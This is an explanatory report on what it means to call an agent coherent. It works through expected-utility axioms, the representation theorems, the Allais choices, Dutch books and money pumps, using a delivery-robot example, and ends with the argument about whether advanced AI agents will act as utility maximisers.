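# Formal definitions of coherent agency and their relation to decision-theoretic coherence

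## What it means to call an agent coherent

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. People, chess programs and robots all count as agents. Researchers call an agent coherent when its preferences, beliefs, goals or actions fit together. The idea comes from the theory of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes that theory as a study of how an agent's attitudes cohere, rather than whether its desires are appropriate or its beliefs reasonable.

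For about fifteen years the word has also mattered in debates about AI safety. A common argument is that an agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility (a term explained below) will sometimes throw away things it values. On this argument, sufficiently advanced AI systems will not do that, so they will act as maximisers, perhaps of something people would not like. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* sets out this argument and rejects its first step. Another essay, *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments*, remarks that discussions of catastrophic risk from AI often depend on an informal concept of a coherent agent. These debates are difficult partly because "coherent" covers at least four different claims.

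### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to a clinic. It can go over the bridge, along the high street or by the canal towpath. The bridge is quickest, but the council closes it on some mornings. The operator has given the robot the goals of arriving soon and keeping charge in its battery.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. On their account, even a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust counts as an agent to some degree, while a speck of dust blown around the room does not. This report uses a looser definition, in which an agent is any system that takes in observations, produces actions, and can be described as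 having beliefs and goals. What else an agent needs is disputed.

An observation is any input the agent receives from outside, such as a camera frame showing a barrier. An action is what the agent does in response, such as turning left at the junction. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that selects the next action based on everything the agent has observed and done so far, for example "take the high street if the camera has shown a barrier on the bridge today". The robot's internal state is its condition at a given moment, including the contents of its memory. Together with the next input, this state determines the robot's next action or the probability of each possible action.

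In this literature, a belief is a probability distribution over the ways the world might be. Before setting out, the robot might give probability 0.2 to the bridge being closed and 0.8 to it being open. The standard model for acting on such beliefs is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which an agent acts for reward in a world whose state it can only partly observe. The robot's problem is a POMDP because the robot can't directly observe whether the bridge is closed, its camera gives an imperfect clue, and quick deliveries earn reward.

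In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) show how an agent's beliefs change in a small POMDP. A corridor has four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move east succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes west, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts with a belief of one third in each of the three look-alike squares. When it moves east and does not find the goal, its belief shifts to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for the first, second and fourth squares. After a second move east without finding the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the agent is probably in the fourth square, past the goal. Kaelbling and colleagues keep the whole distribution rather than only the most likely square because a lost agent may do best to look for a landmark first, and a single best guess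 would not show that it is lost.

A preference is a comparison between options. The robot prefers the high street to the towpath if it ranks the high street higher. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Given the robot's belief above, taking the bridge is a lottery with a 0.8 chance of a quick crossing and a 0.2 chance of a blocked road and a long drive back. A utility is a number that measures how highly the agent ranks an outcome. We can assign the quick crossing a utility of 1 and the blocked road a utility of 0. If the robot then ranks the high street equally with a lottery that has a 0.7 chance of the quick crossing and a 0.3 chance of the blocked road, the high street has utility 0.7. We will assume that the same method gives the towpath a utility of 0.5.

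The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

The bridge's expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and the high street's is 0.7, so a robot that maximises expected utility takes the bridge. It would switch to the high street if the probability it assigns to the bridge being closed rose above 0.3.

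### Four claims in one word

Calling this robot coherent may be a claim about how it ranks its options. Axiomatic coherence means that an agent's preferences satisfy four conditions: it can compare any two lotteries (completeness), its ranking has no cycles (transitivity), small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse its preferences (continuity), and mixing two lotteries with the same third one in the same proportion does not change which of the two it prefers (independence). The corresponding conditions for beliefs are the axioms of probability, so the probabilities the robot assigns to "open" and "closed" must add up to one.

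The simplest failure is a cycle of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who compares cars by whichever feature stands out in each pair, such as speed for one pair, safety for the next and beauty for the last. The robot's software could compare routes the same way. It could rank the bridge above the high street because the bridge is faster, the high street above the towpath because its surface is smoother, and the towpath above the bridge because the ramp up to the bridge drains the battery. Each comparison is reasonable, but no utilities fit all three, because the first two require the bridge to have a higher utility than the towpath and the third requires the opposite.

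An agent is non-exploitable if no sequence of choices it would accept leaves it worse off, by its own preferences, than another sequence open to it. Suppose the depot's robots book time slots on the three routes and can exchange slots by paying charging credits. The robot with cyclic preferences holds a slot on the bridge. It pays one credit to swap this for a slot on the towpath, which it prefers, then another to move from the towpath to the high street, and a third to move from the high street to the bridge. It now has its original slot and three fewer credits. Philosophers call this a money pump. They call the matching trick with bets, which exploits an agent's beliefs, a Dutch book.

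The cycle and the lost credits are separate faults. An observer could find the cycle by inspecting the ranking, without any trades, but the loss also depends on how the robot responds to a series of offers, including whether it remembers what it has already given up. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives this kind of loss as a reason to expect competition to favour agents that look like maximisers. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that, because losses depend on behaviour as well as the ranking, an agent with gaps in its ranking can avoid every loss those gaps might cause simply by following a rule about options it turned down earlier.

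An agent is internally coherent when its internal states relate to one another as their roles as beliefs, values or goals require. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* illustrates the idea with a stored list of numbers in which each entry should equal the sum of the two before it. Checking three neighbouring entries can reveal a corrupted one without reading the rest. An agent's beliefs before and after an observation should satisfy a similar relation. Suppose the robot's image software registers a barrier nine times in ten when the bridge is closed, and one time in twenty when it is open (scaffolding can look like a barrier). The robot starts with its belief of 0.2 that the bridge is closed, and the software registers a barrier. The probability of this was 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22, of which 0.18 comes from the case in which the bridge is closed. By Bayes's rule, the belief should rise to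 0.18 / 0.22, or about 0.82.

If the robot records the barrier in its log but leaves its belief at 0.2, its memory contains evidence of a closure that the belief doesn't reflect. The robot may still rank its options in perfect order by this outdated number, but it will drive up to the barrier.

Unity of purpose, a phrase from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, is the loosest of the four. An agent has it when it trades its goals off against one another in a fairly stable way, so that its actions do not undo each other. Shea's *Representation and Agency* gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants both the food and the good opinion of friends. They will get little of either if they favour the food at one moment and the friends at the next.

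The robot fails here if the weights it gives to speed and battery change with its charge. At 80 per cent charge the speed goal dominates, and it sets off for the clinic at full power. At 60 per cent the battery goal dominates, so it turns round and recharges at the depot until it reaches 80 per cent, when it sets off again. The parcel never arrives, and the battery ends no fuller than it was. The robot is at fault because each leg cancels the one before; a single stop to recharge on a long trip would be fine. Each turn may still be the best move by the robot's weights at that moment, which is why Shea holds that skill at calculating the best means to a goal does not make up for the lack of a stable trade-off.

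Engineers have to guard against this sort of behaviour. In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) describes cases in a simulated grid where a robot faces two equally good routes. If the robot replans at every step, a tiny shift in how it weighs time, risk and energy, for instance as its battery runs down, can flip its first move back and forth while nothing outside changes. Howard proposes modest remedies, such as making the robot commit to a plan for a few steps or having it switch only when the new plan is better by some margin.

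### Consistent and correct

None of the four claims implies that the agent is right about the world. In Levine's example, a drone delivers pizza using a map that labels a highway as the delivery address. The drone can reason faultlessly from that map and still leave the pizza on the highway. Similarly, our robot could have a map that swaps the names of two bridges. It detects a barrier on the mill bridge, raises its belief that the station bridge is closed to 0.82, as Bayes's rule prescribes, and takes a detour to avoid a bridge that is open. Conversely, the robot that ignored the barrier has an incoherent memory, but if the barrier was only scaffolding, its belief happened to be nearer the truth and it gets across.

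Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, build this separation into their definitions. Their test of whether a system updates its beliefs properly looks only at how its internal states change with its inputs, and never at the process that produces those inputs, so a system can pass with beliefs that are "consistent but incorrect". Howard makes a related point about robots that learn from bad experiences. A robot in his grid goes on avoiding a harmless area, at the price of long detours, even when it has full view of a safe shorter route. He describes such patterns as internally coherent but misaligned with reality. (His list of them includes one that he names "belief incoherence", which gives some idea of how freely the word travels.)

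The philosopher Johanna Thoma explains that expected utility theory rules out certain combinations of preferences but doesn't prescribe what an agent's goals should be. A robot that prefers dropping parcels in the canal to delivering them can therefore satisfy every axiom of the theory.

### Behaviour and states

The four claims also differ in what an observer must examine to check them. Some properties belong to behaviour, meaning the actions an agent takes or would take after each possible history. *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments* defines coherence as a property of behaviour, based on how likely a given policy is to come out of a procedure that begins by drawing a reward function at random. Other properties belong to internal states. The stale 0.2, for example, is a fault in the robot's memory, and would still be one on a day when every route led to the same choice.

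Axiomatic coherence, which looks like the most exact of the four, can be a property of behaviour or of internal states, depending on how one defines preference. Many economists take an agent's preferences to be nothing more than its dispositions to choose. Completeness then comes automatically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, given that the agent must always choose something. Most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgements that explain choices. On that reading, the robot might have no judgement about the towpath against the bridge, though it will take one of them if it has to. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* leans towards a middle position, on which some part of an agent's internal workings counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances.

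There is some doubt about whether each sense of coherence is well defined. We can say that the robot failed to update its belief only if we have already decided that a certain number in its memory stands for the probability of a closure. Virgo and colleagues call such an assignment an interpretation map. They find that one system can have several consistent interpretation maps, and that its internal dynamics don't determine which one to use. Unity of purpose raises a different worry, because Shea deliberately keeps his notion of coherence loose, and "fairly stable" doesn't specify how stable.

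It is also unclear which senses imply which. The shuttling robot can have one orderly ranking at 80 per cent charge and a different one at 60. A robot may or may not need a complete ranking to avoid ever losing a credit in trade. A robot that stores no probabilities, only a table of instructions for every possible history, could drive exactly as a careful Bayesian reasoner would. It would pass any behavioural test that the reasoner passes, but it is much harder to say whether it has beliefs that could be coherent or incoherent.

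## The preference axioms and what the representation theorems prove

The coherence axioms concern a single relation between lotteries, written $X \succeq Y$ when an agent ranks $X$ at least as high as $Y$. The agent strictly prefers $X$ to $Y$, written $X \succ Y$, if $X \succeq Y$ holds and $Y \succeq X$ does not. It is indifferent between them, written $X \sim Y$, if $X \succeq Y$ and $Y \succeq X$ both hold. The lottery $pX + (1-p)Z$ gives $X$ with probability $p$ and $Z$ otherwise, where $X$ and $Z$ may themselves be lotteries.

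In this notation the four axioms, as *There are no coherence theorems* states them, are:

- Completeness: for all $X$ and $Y$, $X \succeq Y$ or $Y \succeq X$.
- Transitivity: if $X \succeq Y$ and $Y \succeq Z$, then $X \succeq Z$.
- Continuity: if $X \succ Y \succ Z$, there are probabilities $p$ and $q$, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that $pX + (1-p)Z \succ Y$ and $Y \succ qX + (1-q)Z$.
- Independence: if $X \succ Y$, then $pX + (1-p)Z \succ pY + (1-p)Z$ for every $Z$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.

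Completeness requires the robot to rank every pair of lotteries, and transitivity rules out the cyclic preferences over routes that cost it three credits. Under continuity, if the robot ranks a fast delivery above a slow one and a slow one above losing the parcel, it must accept a gamble between fast delivery and loss in place of the slow delivery when the chance of loss is small enough. Under independence, if the robot prefers the bridge to the high street, it should still prefer the bridge when a coin toss will decide whether the job goes ahead, because a cancelled job is the same whichever route it had picked.

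The strict preference in the independence axiom matters because it excludes some preferences that a weaker version allows but no utilities can represent. One example is a robot that ranks a certain fast delivery above everything else and is indifferent among all other lotteries, so that a 99 per cent chance of fast delivery is no better to it than a lost parcel. No utilities fit these preferences, because fast delivery would need a higher utility than a lost parcel, and then a 99 per cent chance of it would be better too. Yet the robot satisfies the other three axioms and the version of independence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which has "at least as good" in place of strict preference.

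### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that agents who satisfy these axioms are exactly the agents whose preferences expected utility can describe. They stated their axioms in 1944, in the first edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and added the proof in the second edition of 1947. The theorem assumes a finite set of outcomes and a set of lotteries that includes every mixture of its members. It also assumes that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as equal to the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. Under these assumptions, preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that, for all lotteries $X$ and $Y$,

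$$X \succeq Y \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i)$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that $X$ and $Y$ give to outcome $x_i$. A result of this kind is a representation theorem.

The proof constructs utilities from comparisons, using the method that gave the high street its utility of 0.7. Let $A$ be delivery within ten minutes, $B$ delivery within the hour and $C$ a lost parcel, with $A \succ B \succ C$. Give $A$ utility 1 and $C$ utility 0. The robot then compares $B$ with the lottery $pA + (1-p)C$ for larger and larger values of $p$. Completeness guarantees that it can make each comparison. Independence guarantees that a higher chance of $A$ always makes the lottery better, so the robot switches from $B$ to the lottery only once. Continuity guarantees that it is exactly indifferent at the switch. If the switch occurs at $p = 0.6$, then $u(B) = 0.6$.

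This number determines choices the robot has not yet faced. Suppose it must choose between a lottery with even chances of $B$ and $C$ and a lottery with a 35 per cent chance of $A$ and a 65 per cent chance of $C$. Since the robot is indifferent between $B$ and the 60/40 lottery, the axioms let us substitute one for the other, which turns the first lottery into a 30 per cent chance of $A$ and a 70 per cent chance of $C$. The robot should therefore choose the second lottery, and it violates at least one of the axioms if it doesn't. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome against the worst, and that chance is its expected utility.

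The choice of 1 and 0 for the endpoints was arbitrary. We could have given $A$ a utility of 100 and $C$ a utility of 20, in which case $B$ would have had 68. In general, if $u$ represents an agent's preferences, so does any function

$$u' = a\,u + b, \qquad a > 0,$$

and no other utility function does. Mathematicians call this a positive affine change of scale (converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is another). It preserves the proportion between differences, so $B$ is always 60 per cent of the way from $C$ to $A$. It does not preserve zero or the size of a unit, so it is meaningless to claim that one outcome is five times as good as another. The numbers also can't show that one agent cares more about its parcels than another agent does.

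Two sets of utilities that rank outcomes in the same order can represent different preferences between options, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. A walker thinks there is a 0.6 chance of rain. She gives utility 10 to staying dry without an umbrella, 5 to carrying one and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 4, so she prefers to take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so she prefers to leave it.

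### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. A common version uses a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| $L_2$ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| $L_3$ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| $L_4$ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer $L_2$ to $L_1$, and also prefer $L_3$ to $L_4$. They would rather not risk leaving with nothing when they could have $2,400 for sure, but if they will probably leave with nothing anyway, one more losing ticket seems a fair price for a bigger prize. If expected utility describes these preferences, the preference for $L_2$ means that

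$$u(2400) > 0.01\,u(0) + 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.66\,u(2400).$$

Subtracting $0.66\,u(2400)$ from both sides leaves

$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.01\,u(0) + 0.33\,u(2500).$$

The preference for $L_3$ over $L_4$ means that

$$0.67\,u(0) + 0.33\,u(2500) > 0.34\,u(2400) + 0.66\,u(0),$$

and subtracting $0.66\,u(0)$ leaves

$$0.01\,u(0) + 0.33\,u(2500) > 0.34\,u(2400).$$

This is the previous inequality reversed, so no utility function fits both preferences. The algebra holds for any utility function $u$ over money, so the contradiction remains even if people are cautious or value each extra dollar less than the last. It arises because the last 66 tickets pay the same under both options in each pair. Independence therefore requires the agent to ignore them, and without them the two choices are identical.

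Some theorists reply that the table describes the outcomes badly. The philosopher John Broome has developed this view, on which winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is a different outcome from winning nothing in a gamble that was likely to fail. If the two outcomes have different utilities, the contradiction disappears. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that redescribing outcomes this way could reconcile almost any violation with the theory.

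Lara Buchak changes the theory rather than the outcomes. She replaces Savage's counterpart of independence (described below) with a weaker axiom and proves that agents who satisfy the new set of axioms maximise a *risk-weighted* expected utility, in which the influence of a prize depends partly on what else the agent might have won. This theory accommodates the Allais preferences. Since her rule also has a representation theorem, the existence of such a theorem cannot by itself be a reason to prefer expected utility, and the case for expected utility has to come from the axioms.

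### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. That works for a draw of numbered tickets, but the delivery robot isn't given the probability that the bridge is closed. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences.

Savage's agent ranks acts. An act assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and a state is a way things might be that the agent doesn't control, such as the bridge being closed. To find out which of two events the agent considers more likely, we ask which one it would rather bet on for the same prize. Suppose the prize is a charging credit, and the robot would rather bet on two coins both landing heads than on the bridge being closed, but would rather bet on the closure than on three coins all landing heads. If its other bets show that it treats all sequences of tosses of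 the same length as equally likely, it gives the closure a probability between 1/8 and 1/4. Comparisons with longer sequences narrow the range toward a single number.

This method works only for agents whose preferences are regular enough, and Savage stated six axioms to ensure that they are. In words:

1. The ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
2. When two acts have the same outcome in some states, the agent compares them by the remaining states alone (the "sure-thing principle", his counterpart of independence).
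3. The agent ranks outcomes the same way whichever state it is in.
4. The event on which the agent would rather stake a prize does not depend on the size of the prize.
5. The agent is not indifferent among all acts.
6. The states divide so finely that changing an act's outcome on one small enough piece never overturns a strict preference.

If an agent satisfies all six, there is exactly one probability function $P$, and a utility function $u$ unique up to positive affine change, such that the agent ranks each act $f$ by

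$$U(f) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

Stated this way, the theorem shows that the axioms are sufficient for an expected-utility representation, but not that they are all necessary. An agent indifferent among all acts, for example, violates the fifth axiom, but we can still describe it as maximising expected utility by giving every outcome the same utility. The fifth and sixth axioms serve to make the measurement possible, and few people would call an agent irrational for lacking a sufficiently fine set of states.

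To get a single probability function, Savage has to assume that the agent ranks every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including senseless ones, such as an act that gives the robot a quick crossing of the bridge in the state where the bridge is closed. The critics Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes point to "constant acts", which have the same outcome in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their worry with an act that produces total bliss for everyone even in a state where a meteor has wiped out the human race. Making outcomes less detailed would remove some of these senseless acts, but the third axiom needs the detail. For example, a cold drink is worth more on a hot day, so the outcome has to include the weather.

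The sure-thing principle also makes sense only when the agent's choice doesn't affect the probabilities of the states. A smoker might divide the states by how long she will live, but smoking changes the probability of each of those states. Savage would have her use other states, such as how her body is disposed to react to smoke. To set up the problem correctly, the modeller must already know which states the agent considers independent of her acts, even though the procedure is supposed to derive her beliefs.

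### The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided these difficulties by letting preferences, probabilities and utilities all apply to the same things, namely propositions. "The bridge is open" is a proposition, and so is "the robot takes the bridge". An act is simply a proposition that the agent can make true. Jeffrey called the utility of a proposition its desirability, and interpreted it as how welcome the news would be that the proposition is true. If $q_1, q_2, \ldots$ are the different ways in which $q$ could be true, then

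$$D(q) = \sum_i P(q_i \mid q)\,D(q_i).$$

The desirability of taking the bridge is therefore the average desirability of finding it open and finding it closed, weighted by how likely each is given that the robot takes the bridge. States may depend on acts, so the smoker can divide the possibilities by length of life. The robot also does not need to rank a quick crossing of a closed bridge, because it ranks only propositions it considers possible.

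The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem in the 1960s. It assumes a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of propositions, each of which divides into ever finer possibilities. It also assumes two further axioms, averaging and impartiality. Averaging requires that "$p$ or $q$", for incompatible $p$ and $q$, rank no higher than the better of the two and no lower than the worse. Impartiality concerns equally desirable propositions $p$ and $q$. If joining each of them to a third, better or worse proposition leaves them equally desirable, that suggests they are equally probable, and the agent must remain indifferent when any other such proposition replaces the third. Jeffrey admitted that impartiality has less appeal of its own, writing that it "is there because we need it".

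Bolker's conclusion is that some pair of functions, a probability $P$ and a desirability $D$, represents the ranking. The pair is far from unique. Set the desirability of a proposition that is certain to be true at zero, since it is no news at all. Then for any $\lambda$ that keeps $1+\lambda$ and every $1+\lambda D(x)$ positive, the following functions represent the same preferences as $P$ and $D$:

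$$P'(x) = P(x)\,(1 + \lambda D(x)), \qquad D'(x) = D(x)\,\frac{1+\lambda}{1+\lambda D(x)}.$$

Suppose the robot's $P$ gives the bridge a 0.8 chance of being open and a 0.2 chance of being closed, with desirabilities 2 and −8. The average desirability is zero, as required. Taking $\lambda = -1/4$ changes the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6 and the desirabilities to 3 and −2, and the average is still zero. Both descriptions fit every comparison the robot makes between propositions built from the state of the bridge and some coin tosses, even though the robot thinks the bridge is probably open in the first and probably closed in the second.

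In Jeffrey's theory, preferences alone do not settle an agent's beliefs. For economists who accept only what choices reveal, this is a serious defect, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests it may be one of the main reasons they have largely ignored the theory. The philosopher James Joyce finds it reasonable, and he shows that adding a separate relation, "more likely than", with its own axioms yields a single probability function.

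### What "as if" means

An agent that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms ranks lotteries as if it calculated their expected utilities and preferred the highest. "As if" means only that the ranking matches the order of the expected utilities. A robot might contain just a table that lists which lottery to take from each pair. If the table obeys the axioms, we can derive a utility such as $u(B) = 0.6$ for an outcome $B$, but 0.6 would not be stored anywhere in the robot's memory.

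An agent that does calculate need not calculate expected utility. Suppose a robot gives each outcome a positive score $v_i$ and ranks lotteries by the product $\prod_i v_i^{\,p_i}$, where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$. A lottery with even chances of scores 4 and 16 then has a value of 8. This robot ranks lotteries exactly as a robot that maximises expected utility with utilities $\log v_i$ would. The representation theorem applies equally to both, so it can't be used to tell which calculation a robot performs.

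Philosophers who want to use the theorems to show that rational agents maximise expected utility therefore need two further premises. The first is that the axioms are requirements of rational preference. The second is that an agent we can represent as having certain probabilities and utilities really has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Lyle Zynda, calls these the Rationality Condition and the Reality Condition. Zynda and others reject the Reality Condition, partly because the same preferences also fit descriptions that don't use expected utility. One reply is to make the condition true by definition, by stipulating that having utilities just is having the corresponding preferences. Defenders of this reply still have to explain why the expected-utility description is more useful than the alternatives.

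*There are no coherence theorems* points out that trades, bets and losses don't appear in any of the three theorems either. The theorems prove that no utility function can represent cyclic preferences. To conclude that an agent with such preferences will lose something, a money-pump argument needs further assumptions.

### Disagreement about the axioms

The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* defends the Rationality Condition, holding that the theorems provide the most compelling arguments for maximising expected utility because they derive the rule from minimal and plausible constraints. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that rational agents need not comply with expected utility theory, and that engineers could build tool-like AI systems whose preferences are locally coherent but fit no overall utility function.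 Some axioms are more plausible than others, so it makes more sense to judge them one at a time than to accept or reject them all together.

Transitivity is probably the hardest axiom to give up. Broome considers it part of the meaning of "better than". Warren Quinn devised a case against it, in which a man wears a device that delivers electric shocks, with settings from 0 to 1,000. He receives $10,000 each time he moves up a setting, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. At every step it seems reasonable to take the money, but at setting 1,000 he is in agony and would give back all $10 million to return to zero.

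Continuity seems doubtful when an outcome is terrible enough. Many people say they would not risk their lives for $10 at any odds. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a very small risk of death. Most people find independence appealing in the abstract, but some give it up when they face the Allais choices.

Completeness is the most disputed axiom. An agent that always chooses something can still lack a strict preference between two options, either because it is indifferent or because it has a preferential gap, meaning that it ranks neither option at least as high as the other. Completeness allows indifference but forbids gaps. *There are no coherence theorems* gives a test that separates the two. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But someone with no preference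 between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may well still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. If so, they have a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

Many philosophers see nothing irrational in a gap in an agent's preferences, because they think rationality constrains the judgements an agent makes but doesn't require it to judge everything. Instead of completeness, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that the gaps could be filled without breaking the other requirements. Someone with no view on the egg and the album can meet this condition, but someone with a cycle of strict preferences can't, because filling gaps doesn't remove the cycle.

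The economist Robert Aumann thought completeness was the most questionable of the axioms, inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept even as an ideal. His *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does without it. In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated, and repaired it by either strengthening a continuity condition or restricting the theorem to preferences defined by a finite number of linear functions. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, a later paper by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, represents an agent's incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one.

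## Whether avoiding sure losses forces an agent to obey the axioms

Philosophers and AI researchers use exploitation arguments to try to show that breaking the axioms is bad for an agent. These arguments describe a series of bets or trades that an incoherent agent would accept and that would leave it worse off however things turn out.

### Dutch books

Suppose someone gives probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 60 cents to her, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one will pay, so she gets back $1 and loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If she gave each possibility a probability of 0.4, the bookmaker would buy the two tickets from her for 80 cents, and she would owe him $1 the next day. She avoids both losses only if her two probabilities add to one.

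Similar sets of bets exist for every other violation of the probability axioms, and no bookmaker can build one against an agent that satisfies them all. The argument assumes that the agent takes any bet it considers fair and values each dollar as much as the last.

A Dutch book can also exploit a faulty way of updating beliefs. Recall the delivery robot that leaves its belief in a closed bridge at 0.2 when its camera registers a barrier, although Bayes's rule would raise it to 0.82. In the morning it gives probability 0.22 to a barrier, and a bookmaker who knows how it updates sells it two tickets:

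- The bridge ticket costs 0.82 credits and pays one credit if the bridge is closed, with a full refund if the camera registers no barrier.
- The barrier ticket costs 0.11 credits and pays half a credit if the camera registers a barrier.

Both prices are fair by the robot's morning beliefs. If no barrier appears, the robot gets its refund on the bridge ticket and loses the 0.11 it paid for the barrier ticket. If a barrier does appear, it makes 0.39 on the barrier ticket. But it now values the bridge ticket at only 0.20, so it sells the ticket back to the bookmaker at that price, losing 0.62 on that ticket and 0.23 overall. The bookmaker needed to know how the robot updates, but needed no special knowledge of the bridge.

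Dutch books put limits on beliefs and none on preferences. A robot with flawless probabilities could still have cyclic preferences over its routes.

### Money pumps

For preferences, the corresponding trap is the money pump, which cost our robot three credits on its cycle of routes. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives a version set in a dean's office in 1955. A candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 (A) to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), because the title is better and the salary only slightly lower. She prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C) for the same reason. But she prefers C to A, because C pays much more. The dean charges her $20 for each swap, from A to C to B and back to A, so like the robot she pays to end where she began.

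This standard version isn't very convincing, because a candidate who knew the dean's plan could escape it. She would foresee paying to swap B for A, so accepting B would mean ending up with A at a loss. She would rather keep C, so she would stop after one swap.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. Write A⁻ for contract A with a small fee deducted. The candidate holds A, and she knows in advance that the dean will make these offers, ending as soon as she accepts one:

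1. She can have A⁻.
2. If she refuses, she can have B.
3. If she refuses again, she can have C, and if she turns that down too, she keeps A for free.

She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. So when the dean offers B, her real choice is between B and C, and she would take B. When he offers A⁻, her real choice is therefore between A⁻ and B. If the fee is small enough, she still prefers A⁻ to B, so she pays it. Her foresight causes this loss, since she could have kept A by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that with a longer series of offers she would pay more than a million dollars.

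This is a strong argument against cycles. It assumes that some fee is small enough not to reverse her preference for A over B, and that only the options still open to her affect each choice.

### The argument about advanced AI

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. With this term, we can state the argument that has made exploitation important in AI safety:

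1. An agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximising expected utility.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed an early version of this argument in a 2007 paper on self-improving AI. He set out to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's result by assuming that an agent has no vulnerabilities, instead of assuming the axioms. *Coherence theorems*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, repeats his best-known illustration, in which someone who prefers Oakland to San Francisco, San Francisco to San Jose, and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxis.

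The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument further and based it on a family of theorems. In his view, they all point to the same structure, so an agent that doesn't defeat its own aims will look like an expected utility maximiser. Arbital concludes that if the process that made an AI powerful has also removed all the self-defeating behaviour that humans can spot, the AI will probably look coherent to us. It could still have flaws that only a cleverer observer could exploit.

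One member of the family, the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald, does concern dominated strategies. It starts with a set of possible worlds, a numerical utility for each outcome, and an agent whose observations rule out some of the worlds. Wald proved that every undominated strategy for acting on those observations is one a Bayesian reasoner would choose, given some prior probabilities over the worlds.

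The robot's routes illustrate this, leaving out observations. As before, the bridge has utility 1 if it is open and 0 if closed, and the high street has 0.7 either way. Suppose there is also a ferry, with utility 0.8 if the bridge is open and 0.3 if it is closed (because of the queues). Neither the bridge nor the high street alone dominates the ferry. But a robot that tosses a coin between them gets an average of 0.85 when the bridge is open and 0.35 when it is closed, which beats the ferry in both cases. The ferry is also never the best choice, whatever the probability that the bridge is open. Above 0.7, the bridge has the highest expected utility, and below 0.7, the high street does.

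To work out that coin toss, we needed utilities that we could average. Wald's theorem assumes these utilities and shows that an agent that avoids dominated strategies acts as if it had probabilities. It doesn't show that the agent must have utilities.

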